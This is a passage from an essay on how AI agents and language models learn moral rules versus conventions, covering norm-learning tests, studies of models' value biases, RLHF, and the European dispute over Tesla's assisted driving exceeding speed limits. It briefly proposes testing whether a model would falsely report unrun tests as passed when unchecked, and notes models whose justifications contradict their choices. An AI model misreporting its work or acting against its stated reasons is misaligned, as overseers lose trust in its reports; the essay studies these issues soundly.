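An agent that mistakes a convention for a moral rule will be rigid. It will insist that guests take off their shoes after the host has told them not to bother, and criticize foreigners for following their own customs. If it had learned to drive in Sweden before September 1967, it would have kept driving on the left after the country switched to the right that month.

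The opposite mistake, treating every rule as a convention, is usually worse, because the agent will then drop any rule when someone in authority says so. A care robot should stop hurrying visitors out at eight if the hospital changes its visiting hours. But if it starts restraining patients roughly because a manager allows it, it is treating a rule against hurting people like a rule about visiting hours. The philosopher Neil Levy describes psychopaths in similar terms, as people for whom hurting someone is no more wrong than double-parking, though the later prison study casts doubt on that description.

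Since these mistakes have different costs, an agent need not be certain before it refuses. Suppose it receives permission to break a rule. If the rule is conventional, refusing costs 1 unit of inconvenience. If the rule is moral, going ahead does 20 units of harm. With a probability p that the rule is moral, going ahead is better only if

20p < 1 − p,

which means that p must be below 1/21, or about 5%. In Alder or Birch, where p is 50%, the agent should keep its shoes off, or better still, ask. It should also ask people other than the one who gave permission, because a manager who allows rough treatment is not a good judge of whether permission makes it acceptable.

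### Testing machines on the distinction

Olson proposes turning Turiel's task into a test for programs that learn norms. The researcher trains the program on correct judgments and then on a set with the judgments reversed, in which, for instance, hitting people with a bat is fine. The program should still condemn moral offenses but accept the conventional ones that the new data permit. The table shows what different programs would do if the test contained ten offenses of each kind.

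| Program | Moral offenses it still condemns | Conventional offenses it now accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Draws the distinction | 10 | 10 |
| Believes its latest data | 0 | 10 |
| Never changes its mind | 10 | 0 |

A program has to do well on both conventional and moral rules, because it can get a perfect score on conventions just by copying people, and on moral rules just by never changing its behavior when theirs changes.

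Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, built a program with fixed moral prohibitions and rules for reasoning from them. They report that it could still judge moral situations correctly after hostile training, and could also learn conventions. This shows that a program can distinguish moral rules from conventions, but it did not learn the moral rules from behavior, because the designers had built them in. Olson acknowledges the objection that this gives the designers more authority than the people who supply the later data. He answers that the built-in principles should be abstract enough to depend less on any one society.

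There is little direct evidence on whether language models distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. DailyAI describes an experiment in which GPT-4 and 68 undergraduates answered the same ten questions about moral and conventional offenses. The underlying paper, *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), concerns how people react to a model's moral answers, not whether the model's verdicts would change if an authority allowed the act.

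Even a model that answered Turiel's questions perfectly might only be repeating its training data, since his examples have been in textbooks for decades. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) found that tests using familiar material can overstate a model's ability. They gave six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 12 moral scenarios from published research, and 590 people compared the answers with ones written by ordinary people. All six models did at least as well as the human writers. In new scenarios that mixed morally important details with irrelevant ones, several models were significantly worse than people at finding the important details. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

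A model's justifications may also be a poor guide to its choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, 2026) collected over 600 responses to six moral dilemmas from 13 models. Nearly all the responses, regardless of model size, appealed to the kind of general principle that Kohlberg placed at the highest stages of moral development. But some models consistently gave justifications that did not match the action they chose. On Turiel's task, such a model might explain that hitting is wrong because it hurts people and still approve of hitting once the teacher allows it, so researchers should check both the explanation and the judgment.

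NormGym cannot currently show whether a model distinguishes moral rules from conventional ones, because its hidden norms are arbitrary. Researchers could add a norm whose violation visibly injures another agent, and enforce it with the same penalty as a norm about which door to use. They could then announce that neither norm applies any more and remove the penalties. A model that started using any door but still avoided injuring others would be distinguishing the two norms in its behavior, although this might reflect a general tendency to avoid harm from its earlier training.

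Other researchers look for the distinction inside the models. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that the internal directions for six areas of morality, such as care and fairness, share a component that is specific to morality. However, the comparison was with concepts unrelated to morality, not with conventional rules. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines whether, in 14 models, the parts that researchers have called moral respond to moral content, to judgments about any norm, or only to cue words. One earlier study it describes identified "moral" neurons by comparing moral and immoral statements, with neutral statements as the control. A neuron that responds to a sentence about theft but not to one about the weather may be detecting any broken rule, so the comparison should also include broken conventions,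 such as a child wearing pajamas to school.

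## Do language models learn what people do or what they approve of?

A driving network learns from recordings of people driving, but a language model learns about driving mostly from what people have written about it. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This text includes traffic laws, accident reports, complaints about tailgaters and excuses for speeding, so unlike a driving log, it contains a lot of approval and disapproval, though how often each appears doesn't match how often people feel it. After pretraining, developers usually train the model further on people's judgments of its answers.

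### What people write down

People rarely write about ordinary conduct. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 pedestrians at the red light cross and 400 wait, and people mention one in 100 crossings and one in 1,000 waits. The text would then contain about six mentions of crossing and 0.4 of waiting, and a learner that took it at face value would conclude that 94% of people cross, when only 60% do. Text can also make a violation look rarer than it is. If Tesla's figure is right, nearly every driver rolls through stop signs, but hardly anyone mentions it, while every driving handbook contains the rule against it.

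Text can misrepresent approval too, because people who object to something probably write about it more than people who don't mind. In one version of the earlier freeway example, 35% of drivers disapproved of going 75 mph and 65% approved. If the objectors are ten times as likely to post about it, 84% of the posts will condemn a speed that most drivers approve of. Formal rules also appear in text word for word, but people seldom write that they have stopped caring about a rule.

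A model can learn both descriptive and injunctive norms, since people often write things like "everyone does it, but you shouldn't". But many requests don't specify which norm the answer should reflect.

### Between the average and the ideal

*Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4's answers stay close to what is common or move toward what is ideal. The researchers invented a hobby called glubbing so they could control both what was common and what was ideal. Each prompt listed the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 10, and gave each person a grade. In one version, glubbing was healthy and more hours earned better grades; in another, fewer hours did. The researchers asked GPT-4 either for the average or for the first number that came to mind, and repeated each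 question 100 times.

GPT-4 reported the average accurately in every version. But its "first number" averaged 46.7 hours when more glubbing was better and 36.5 when less was better, a shift of 8.5 hours upward but only 1.7 downward. It did not shift significantly when the prompt contained no grades or random ones. The model could therefore describe the descriptive norm correctly and still lean toward the ideal when it gave an example.

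The same study's test on 36 familiar subjects is less convincing. GPT-4's first number fell on the ideal side of its own average for 24 of them. But GPT-4 tended to answer about 3 whatever the question, including 3.7 for the number of calories a person consumes in a day. Most of the ideals were lower than the averages, so an answer of 3 would often fall on the ideal side by accident.

GPT-4's averages and ideals are more informative, because people had answered the same questions in an earlier study. The table compares five of them.

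| Subject | People's average | People's ideal | GPT-4's average | GPT-4's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies a person tells in a week | 9.6 | 1.2 | 8.5 | 0 |
| High school students who drink underage (%) | 35.8 | 13.7 | 32.6 | 0 |
| Adults who smoke (%) | 22.8 | 6.2 | 20.4 | 0 |
| Times a parent punishes a child in a month | 6.6 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Times a person swears in a day | 8.7 | 5.9 | 80 | 0 |

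Except on swearing, GPT-4's estimates of what people do were close to people's own, but its ideals were stricter. It gave an ideal of zero for 19 topics, while people's average ideal was zero for only one. Averaging may explain part of this difference, because if most people answered zero for underage drinking and a few answered 50%, the average would still be above zero. Even so, an agent that took GPT-4's ideals as the injunctive norm would treat every white lie as wrong.

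*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025) extends the earlier work. Its summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), reports that answers shifted toward the ideal across 500 concepts and 15 models, and that larger models showed a stronger shift. In one case study, GPT-4 played a doctor and recommended shorter-than-average recovery times significantly more often than chance would predict. A hospital that relied on such answers could send patients home too early.

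*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that models trained to follow instructions may describe a distribution well but fail to draw from it at random. A model that repeats one number too often could therefore miss the average for reasons unrelated to values. That alone would not explain the glubbing result, because reversing the grades moved the answers by about ten hours.

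### Is it right, do people do it, and do you?

In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), researchers asked six models about someone who witnesses a crime. The crimes included assaults, from a shove in a hallway to a beating that hospitalized the victim, and the culprit ranged from a stranger to a family member. For each case, they asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and whether the model itself would.

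On average, the models answered yes over 90% of the time when asked what is right and when asked about their own choice, but about 50% of the time when asked what people do. For example, o3-mini answered that it was right to report a best friend who had broken into a home, but that loyalty would stop people from doing so. The models distinguished the two norms, and their own choices matched what they called right. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and the study has no data on how often real witnesses report such crimes.

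The models may also be stricter than people. Minor crimes made up a quarter of the cases, so an average above 90% means the models called reporting right in more than 60% of the minor cases, even if they did so in every more serious one. Many people would surely object to someone who reported her brother for shoving someone in a hallway. "Is it right?" asks for the model's own verdict, although the researchers treat it as a question about the injunctive norm. "Do most people approve?" would be closer to that norm.

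### Stated values and chosen actions

A language model's written choice is not an action, but even written choices sometimes conflict with the model's stated values. Kasat studied six dilemmas and found that models' choices matched their justifications fairly well overall. The mismatch was largest in mid-sized models such as Llama 4 Scout and smallest in large reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1.

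A model can describe a norm accurately and still apply it badly. In *Reading the Room* (2026), a newcomer agent inferred a community's norm from debate transcripts and then edited its own contributions to fit. More accurate descriptions did not reliably stop the newcomer from also copying the community's incidental habits, and sometimes it copied them more.

A better test of the gap would give a model something to gain from breaking a norm it endorses. Researchers could ask the model whether a programmer should ever report that software passed tests the programmer didn't run, then give the model a job where the tests are slow and nobody seems to check. NormGym comes closer to this than the dilemmas do, because its models act, but it penalizes every violation.

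### Pretraining and training on preferences

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the text, while later training rewards it for answers that people prefer. The second stage, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. In theory, the best policy is then

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) e^(r(a)/β),

where π₀(a) is the pretrained model's probability of giving answer a, r(a) is the reward for it, and β is the strength of the penalty. This is the same formula as for demonstrations with exponentiated approval ratings, with k equal to 1/β.

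If a model writes stories about the red light, training with the same ratings as before and β = 1 reduces the share of stories with a crossing from 60% to 6.9%. The result is partly descriptive and partly prescriptive, like the answers about glubbing. But the reward depends on the question, so if someone asks what share of pedestrians cross and raters reward accurate answers, training does not move the model's answer away from 60%.

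The evidence fits this account only loosely. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* reports that the pull toward the ideal increases with RLHF and with training to follow instructions, but the researchers say they have separated the sources of this pull "only coarsely". The 2026 study of sampling concludes that models' failure to draw random answers comes from the later training. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* reports that training on preferences makes a model's answers less varied, but its experiment tested concepts, such as the colors people associate with words, rather than norms.

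Neither study of moral dilemmas can separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training, because neither reports results for a model that had only pretraining. The study of witnesses compared two versions of OLMo, but both had received further training. Kasat attributes the high-minded justifications that nearly all the models gave to later training, but the type of training had no significant effect on how high they ranked on Kohlberg's scale.

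Researchers could learn more by asking the same model, after each stage of training, what people do and what they approve of. They could compare its answers with a survey that covers both, such as the AAA Foundation's, as long as the survey is newer than the model's training data. If the model answered both questions accurately after pretraining but underestimated how many drivers speed after preference training, the preference training would probably have caused the error.

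### Using a model as a rater

Paying people to rate 8,192 driving cases would cost about $8,200 at the prices used earlier, and a model could do it for far less. Kilov and colleagues warn that predicting people's verdicts is different from reasoning well about morality. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to math problems would reproduce their mistakes. Designers can still use a model to measure the injunctive norm, because that norm is what people approve of, even when they are mistaken. But the model's ratings don't prove that an action is right.

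Direct evidence that the models agree with human raters is limited. In the study of witnesses, four annotators judged whether the witness should report the crime in 80 scenarios, and all four agreed on 61% of them. The models ranked the scenarios in nearly the same order as the annotators, with a rank correlation above 0.90, but their rates of reporting differed from the annotators' by 23 percentage points on average. The comparison is also odd because it set the models' answers about what people do against the annotators' judgments of what people should do.

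An average error of that size, about 0.9 points on a scale from 1 to 5, would matter if a designer used ratings to weight demonstrations. Stop signs required a steep weighting, in which each point multiplied a demonstration's weight by nearly 8. With that weighting, the error would make the weight more than six times too large or too small.

Models also make errors that people seldom make. Kilov and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers reversed models' moral verdicts by rewording a scenario without changing its moral content. Models also struggle with scenarios full of irrelevant details, and a clip of real driving contains many.

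Asking the same model 20 times does not replace asking 20 raters. Kilov and his colleagues collected five responses per model to each scenario, but used only the first because the responses were so similar. If 60 park visitors approve of loose dogs and 40 disapprove, a model might approve every time, and the designer would not learn that visitors were divided.

The most serious risk is that the model reports what people commonly say, not what they approve of. Most of the Saudi men in the experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. If men like these don't voice their support in public, a model trained on what they write may learn the same mistaken view of what other men approve of. Instructing the model to give people's honest opinions would help little if its training data lacks them.

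A designer could pay about $400 to have people anonymously rate 400 randomly chosen driving cases, then use their ratings to correct the model's. This should reveal whether the model is generally too strict. It would probably miss an error that affects one case in 1,000, even if that case is a collision with a pedestrian.

### Why no single kind of feedback is enough

In *Learning Normativity*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that norms cannot be learned from behavior alone or from feedback taken at face value. His main example is how children learn a language. They hear the people around them make mistakes but mostly learn to tell those mistakes from correct usage, whereas GPT models copy the mistakes when they imitate text as it is.

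They can't do this just by trusting corrections, because teachers make mistakes and even dictionaries contain spelling errors. They also can't rely on explicit rules, since native speakers can't state most of the grammar they follow. Demski concludes that a learner should use behavior, approval and rules as evidence, but treat any single piece of evidence as possibly wrong. It should also learn how to interpret feedback. For instance, if it finds that one rater calls every lie unacceptable, it might give that rater's judgments of white lies less weight.

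Language is an easier case than the red light because most speakers get most words right, so a child can usually assume that the rare form is the mistake. At the red light, a learner who made the same assumption would conclude that the 400 people who waited were mistaken. It would need other evidence, such as the 12 rebukes, to learn that the majority was breaking a norm.

If all of a learner's evidence is suspect, as Demski holds, the learner may still be able to correct some errors by checking different kinds of evidence against one another. If behavior, ratings and written rules are each wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority of the three is wrong only about 10% of the time. This helps a language model less, because it learns about all three largely from the same text. If the people who complain about loose dogs also write most of the posts about what dog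 owners do and what the park allows, all three kinds of evidence will be wrong together.

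## Should an agent follow a violation that everyone tolerates?

Suppose a learner has correctly worked out that the limit on a freeway is 65 mph, that most cars go faster, and that drivers tolerate speeds up to about 76, as in the earlier example. It still can't choose a speed based on tolerance alone, because people may tolerate behavior that is dangerous, or that they accept only from other people.

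The agent could obey the formal rule, do anything that people tolerate, or break the rule only when its purpose allows it. The table shows what each policy would permit.

| Situation | Obey the rule | Use the tolerated range | Follow the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving 70 mph in light traffic where the limit is 65 | No | Yes | No |
| Crossing a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck, with a clear view | No | Yes | Yes |
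| Crossing on red when the signal is stuck and the road is empty | No | Yes | Yes |
| Driving 85 mph to get a choking child to the hospital | No | Yes, if people know the reason | Yes, if the time saved is worth the risk |

### Obeying the rule or using the slack

Obeying the speed limit protects people whose interests drivers may not consider when they tolerate speeding. Surveys of drivers show what speeds drivers accept, but those speeds also affect a child who walks to school along the road. The public authority that sets the limit is supposed to consider both, and it publishes the limit, so anyone can challenge it or check whether a car obeyed it. The tolerated margin above the limit has no official value, so two manufacturers could easily arrive at different ones. Some of that margin also exists because people can't watch the speedometer all the time, a reason that doesn't apply to a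 computer.

A policy of never breaking a rule works badly in situations the rule-makers didn't foresee. A car that never crosses a double yellow line will sit behind a broken-down truck until someone moves it. Designers can write exceptions for some of these cases, but they won't think of them all.

The best argument for using the tolerated range is that officials often set rules knowing how closely people will follow them. If a council sets a limit of 25 mph expecting people to drive 30, a car that holds exactly 25 follows a stricter rule than the council intended and may surprise the drivers behind it. Tesla already judges its customers partly by the traffic around them. Its *Safety Score*, a rating of how safely they drive, describes excessive speeding as going over 85 mph or significantly faster than nearby vehicles.

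But people often put up with things they disapprove of. Bystanders did not object to 588 of 600 crossings at the red light, though nearly everyone thought people should wait. Even when people do approve of a violation, they may not approve of a machine committing it. Jackson's model has a separate approval curve for each situation, and people may think it matters whether a person or a computer is driving. There seems to be no published curve for self-driving cars.

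### What if everyone did it?

Psychologists have studied when people think a rule's purpose allows an exception. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) told participants about a lake where people could use a new, more effective fishing hook. The fish would survive if a few people used it but not if many did. Participants thought it was less acceptable for one man to use the hook if many others wanted to use it than if few did, even though his use alone would do no harm in either case. They seemed to be asking what would happen if everyone who wanted to use the hook did so. Children showed a similar pattern.

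*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants accepted some reasons for cutting in line at places such as a deli and an airport, and rejected others. *When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) found that both the consequences for the people present and the question "what if everyone did it?" help explain such judgments.

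An example with invented numbers shows how the question separates good excuses from bad ones. A deli serves 30 customers an hour, spending two minutes on each. If three customers want only a cup of water, which takes ten seconds, letting them go first delays the others by at most half a minute. If 15 customers are in a hurry and all go first, a patient customer could wait an extra half hour.

Ordinary speeding fails this test. Under Göran Nilsson's power model, a common rule of thumb, fatal crashes rise with the fourth power of average speed. One driver going 55 km/h instead of 50 hardly changes the average, but if everyone did so, fatal crashes would rise by about 46% (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46).

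The answer also depends on how the agent describes its action. "What if everyone crossed on red?" sounds disastrous, but "what if everyone crossed on red when the road was empty?" sounds harmless. An agent trying to justify a violation could keep adding details until the violation sounded harmless.

An agent also has to recognize real exceptions, which are rare. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 red lights involve an emergency that justifies running the light. An agent that recognizes 90% of these, and wrongly sees an emergency at 1% of the other lights, will run 9 lights with good reason and about 100 without one. More than 90% of its violations will be mistakes, even though it judges 99% of the lights correctly. I think this is the most serious problem with letting machines reason from purposes, and a reason to limit exceptions to conditions that the machine can detect very reliably.

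Language models can help identify a rule's purpose, but the evidence on how well they judge exceptions is old, and current models may do much better. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 148 scenarios about cutting in line, damaging property and jumping into a pool. A method that led the model through questions about the rule's purpose and the people affected beat the other models by 6.2 points on F1, a measure of accuracy.

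### The European dispute

European governments have been arguing about the same choice since April 10, 2026, when the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving. RDW used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval rules, which allows exemptions for new technology. By early December, eleven other EU countries had recognized the approval, as SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026) reports, and Tesla had renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

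In Europe, the system has two functions that can make it exceed the speed limit. Speed Offset lets the driver choose a margin above the detected limit. Contextual Max Speed lets the system adjust its maximum speed to its surroundings, which can include the speed of other cars.

The Swedish Transport Administration objected in a letter dated April 30. Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) quotes its warning that letting automated systems "systematically exceed legal speed limits" could undermine both the law and the expected safety benefits. The Administration recommended voting against EU-wide approval unless Tesla removed the ability to speed. The Swedish Transport Agency, a separate body, represents Sweden on the voting committee and was still working out its position in June.

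The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, says that Speed Offset is also illegal, as Auto.cz reports in *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity*. UN Regulation 171, which governs driver assistance, forbids a system to let the driver set a default margin that would take its maximum speed above the limit. ETSC says the Dutch exemptions don't cover this function. In its own summary of its exemption requests, Tesla asks to exceed the limit to suit surrounding traffic but doesn't mention a margin chosen by the driver, which is consistent with ETSC's claim.

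ETSC's case against Contextual Max Speed is more about policy than law. It accepts that a car may work out the limit from the road layout and markings, but not from the speed of other cars, because those cars may be speeding. In a public statement covered by Europa Press in *Grupo de seguridad de la UE pide retrasar la votación* (2026), ETSC said that the function lets a car use other drivers' violations to justify its own, and that approval would give every manufacturer a model for ignoring limits. In this report's terms, ETSC objects to a car that follows the descriptive norm and treats it as permission.

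Officials in countries that approved the system, including Estonia and Denmark, reply that the driver remains responsible. In a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, a spokesman for the Flemish transport ministry said that the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible" and must step in if the system fails to apply a traffic rule.

Holding the driver responsible is reasonable for Speed Offset, because the driver chooses the margin. It works less well for Contextual Max Speed, where the system chooses the speed and the driver has to notice and overrule it. It is weakest when the screen shows the wrong limit, as it often did in the Belgian road test. ETSC says the testers used neither function, so a driver's setting probably didn't cause the speeding they recorded. Making the driver responsible also determines only who answers for a violation, so a government can hold drivers fully responsible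 and still refuse to approve a car designed to speed.

The recent cut in the largest margin, from 50% to 10%, was a compromise between Tesla and Germany, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. France had a different objection. In July, its transport minister refused the system because it could do 70 in a 50 zone if the surrounding traffic went faster, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne*. A cap on the driver's margin doesn't obviously prevent that. Even so, the minister said on December 4 that France would vote for approval, as Reuters reported in *La France va soutenir l'autorisation de la technologie d'aide à la conduite*.

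The committee, which had met twice without voting, put a possible vote on its agenda for December 15. The outcome was still open when France announced its support. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states and 65% of the EU's population. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) calculates that the 12 countries already allowing the system have 28.6% of the population, and that Germany and France would bring the total to 14 countries and 62.4%. Even these votes are not certain, because countries that recognized the Dutch approval don't have to vote yes.

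A rejection would require the Netherlands to withdraw its approval within six months. Acceptance would require the European Commission to adapt Regulation 171 to the system, according to SicurAUTO.it. If the adapted regulation let cars keep pace with speeding traffic, the current exemption would become part of the formal rules.

### Is it safer to match traffic?

Tesla's case rests partly on the idea that a car is safer when it keeps pace with the others. On September 1, 2026, it published evidence that it had given EU governments in April. ecomento's *Tesla veröffentlicht FSD-Sicherheitsdaten für Europa* (2026) reports Tesla's claim that the system drives no faster than surrounding traffic 98% of the time, but the figure in the study covers only high-speed cases in which the car was already over the detected limit. Tesla also reports that the car drove no faster than the fastest vehicle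 around it in 99.9% of cases. This is a weak test, because the car can pass it by matching a single reckless driver nearby.

These figures describe speeds and don't show that the cars would have crashed more often at the limit. Tesla says that drivers using the system in Europe had 4.1 times fewer crashes than people driving manually, over 100 million km, but Clubic notes that no independent body has audited this. Tesla's larger fleet studies don't control for weather, time of day or traffic density. More importantly, all these comparisons are between the system and human drivers. To test whether matching traffic is safer, Tesla would have to compare the system with a version that keeps to the limit.

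The Dutch evidence has the same gap. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and concludes that the system is at least as safe as other driver assistance. It attributes this to strict monitoring of the driver. It also reports about 24 million km on Dutch roads without any "relevant incidents". At roughly five deaths per billion km, a typical rate in western Europe, human drivers would cause about 0.12 deaths over that distance, so the absence of deaths is very weak evidence that the system is safe.

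The belief that matching traffic is safer goes back largely to David Solomon's 1964 study of American rural highways. He compared the speeds of about 10,000 drivers involved in crashes with those of 290,000 others, and found that drivers near the average speed had fewer crashes than slower or faster drivers. But the speeds before the crashes were estimates, often by the drivers themselves, and a car that had slowed to turn off the road counted as slow. *Accidents, Speed Deviation and Speed Limits* (West and Dunn, 1971) left out turning vehicles, and much of the extra risk for slow cars disappeared.

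In *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement* (1997), Kloeden, McLean and colleagues reconstructed the speeds of 151 cars involved in injury crashes in 60 km/h zones in Adelaide. They compared each with four cars that passed the same place under similar conditions. The risk of an injury crash roughly doubled with every 5 km/h above 60, and they found no clear increase for cars that went slower than the rest. The sample is small, but the design avoids the main problems with Solomon's study.

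Another argument uses data from whole roads or regions. The economist Charles Lave (1985), in *Speeding, Coordination, and the 55 MPH Limit*, found that American states where drivers' speeds varied more had more deaths, while average speed made no clear difference. Gary Davis (2002) replied in *Is the claim that 'variance kills' an ecological fallacy?* that such data can't show what makes an individual driver safer.

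The Adelaide result shows how crashes can increase with speed differences even when being slower than other cars adds no danger. Suppose that only a car's own speed matters. If the risk at 60 km/h is 1, it is 2 at 65 and 4 at 70. When everyone drives at 65, the average risk is 2. When half drive at 60 and half at 70, the average speed is the same but the average risk is 2.5. A driver who sped up from 60 to 70 to match traffic would quadruple her own risk.

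More recent evidence also counts against higher speeds. In 2019, Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, estimated that raising a state's maximum speed limit by 5 mph was associated with 8% more deaths per mile driven on interstates and freeways, and 3% more on other roads.

A slow car can still cause harm. On a two-lane road it may tempt others into dangerous overtaking, and merging onto a freeway far below the speed of traffic is risky. These are good reasons to match the speed of traffic briefly in particular places. They don't justify driving 44 in a 30 zone, where the danger to a child who steps into the road depends on the car's own speed, regardless of how fast other cars are going.

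### When the violator is a machine

A manufacturer can make the choice to speed for thousands of cars, whereas a driver makes it for only one. By September 2026, more than 70,000 Tesla drivers in five European countries were using the system and covering over a million km a day. A manufacturer that asks "what if everyone did it?" is therefore partly asking a practical question about its own fleet.

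Suppose 100 cars use a road with a 50 km/h limit. Forty drive at 50 and the others drive at 60, so the average is 56. If 20 of the slower drivers switch to a system that matches the median car, their cars will speed up to 60 and the average will rise to 58. If 20 of the faster drivers instead switch to a system that obeys the limit, the average will fall to 54. Most cars will then be driving at 50, so a system that matched the median would slow down too. A system that copies the cars around it can still change the average speed, because it replaces a driver who might have behaved differently.

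Central control also makes violations easier to stop. Tesla removed the rolling-stop function from its cars with one software update, which no campaign aimed at human drivers could match.

Glares and honks help keep tolerated violations from going too far, since a driver who gets an angry look may slow down. They affect a driverless car's behavior only if they reach someone who can change its software, and there seems to be no systematic evidence on how often they do. Tesla removed the rolling stop after meetings with the safety regulator, while former labelers told Reuters that speeding in their clips got low priority. If informal disapproval doesn't reach the manufacturer, it can't limit how far the car takes a tolerated violation.

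The evidence on responsibility is better. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car under shared human and machine control killed a pedestrian. When only the human or only the machine made an error, participants mostly blamed the one that made it. When both made errors, they blamed the machine less. This matters for the approving states' position because when a supervised car speeds and its driver fails to intervene, both have made errors. People may blame the driver and pay too little attention to the manufacturer's design, though judgments about imaginary deaths may not carry over to everyday speeding.

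Machines can also change how people treat one another. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 300 people, in pairs, remotely drive small robotic vehicles toward each other on a road where someone had to give way. Automatic braking made people more willing to give way. Automatic steering kept them from getting into the habit of taking turns, even after the researchers switched it off. This is direct evidence that driver assistance can weaken a cooperative norm, but the experiment was a short game and tested giving way, not speeding.

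It is unknown whether people would come to approve of speeding because automated cars do it. Deutchman and colleagues found that learning a behavior is common makes people think that others approve of it, but they studied behavior by humans, not machines. People might ignore what machines do, or they might assume that a regulator who approved the car also approved its speed.

Researchers could find out by comparing European countries, since they are adopting the system at different times. They could record the speeds of ordinary cars on similar streets in Italy, which recognized the approval in November, and in a country that hasn't allowed the system. They could also ask residents of both countries what they think of driving 10% over the limit, and repeat the survey as the number of automated cars grows. Few of these cars are on the road yet, so any effect would probably be too small to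 detect in the first year.
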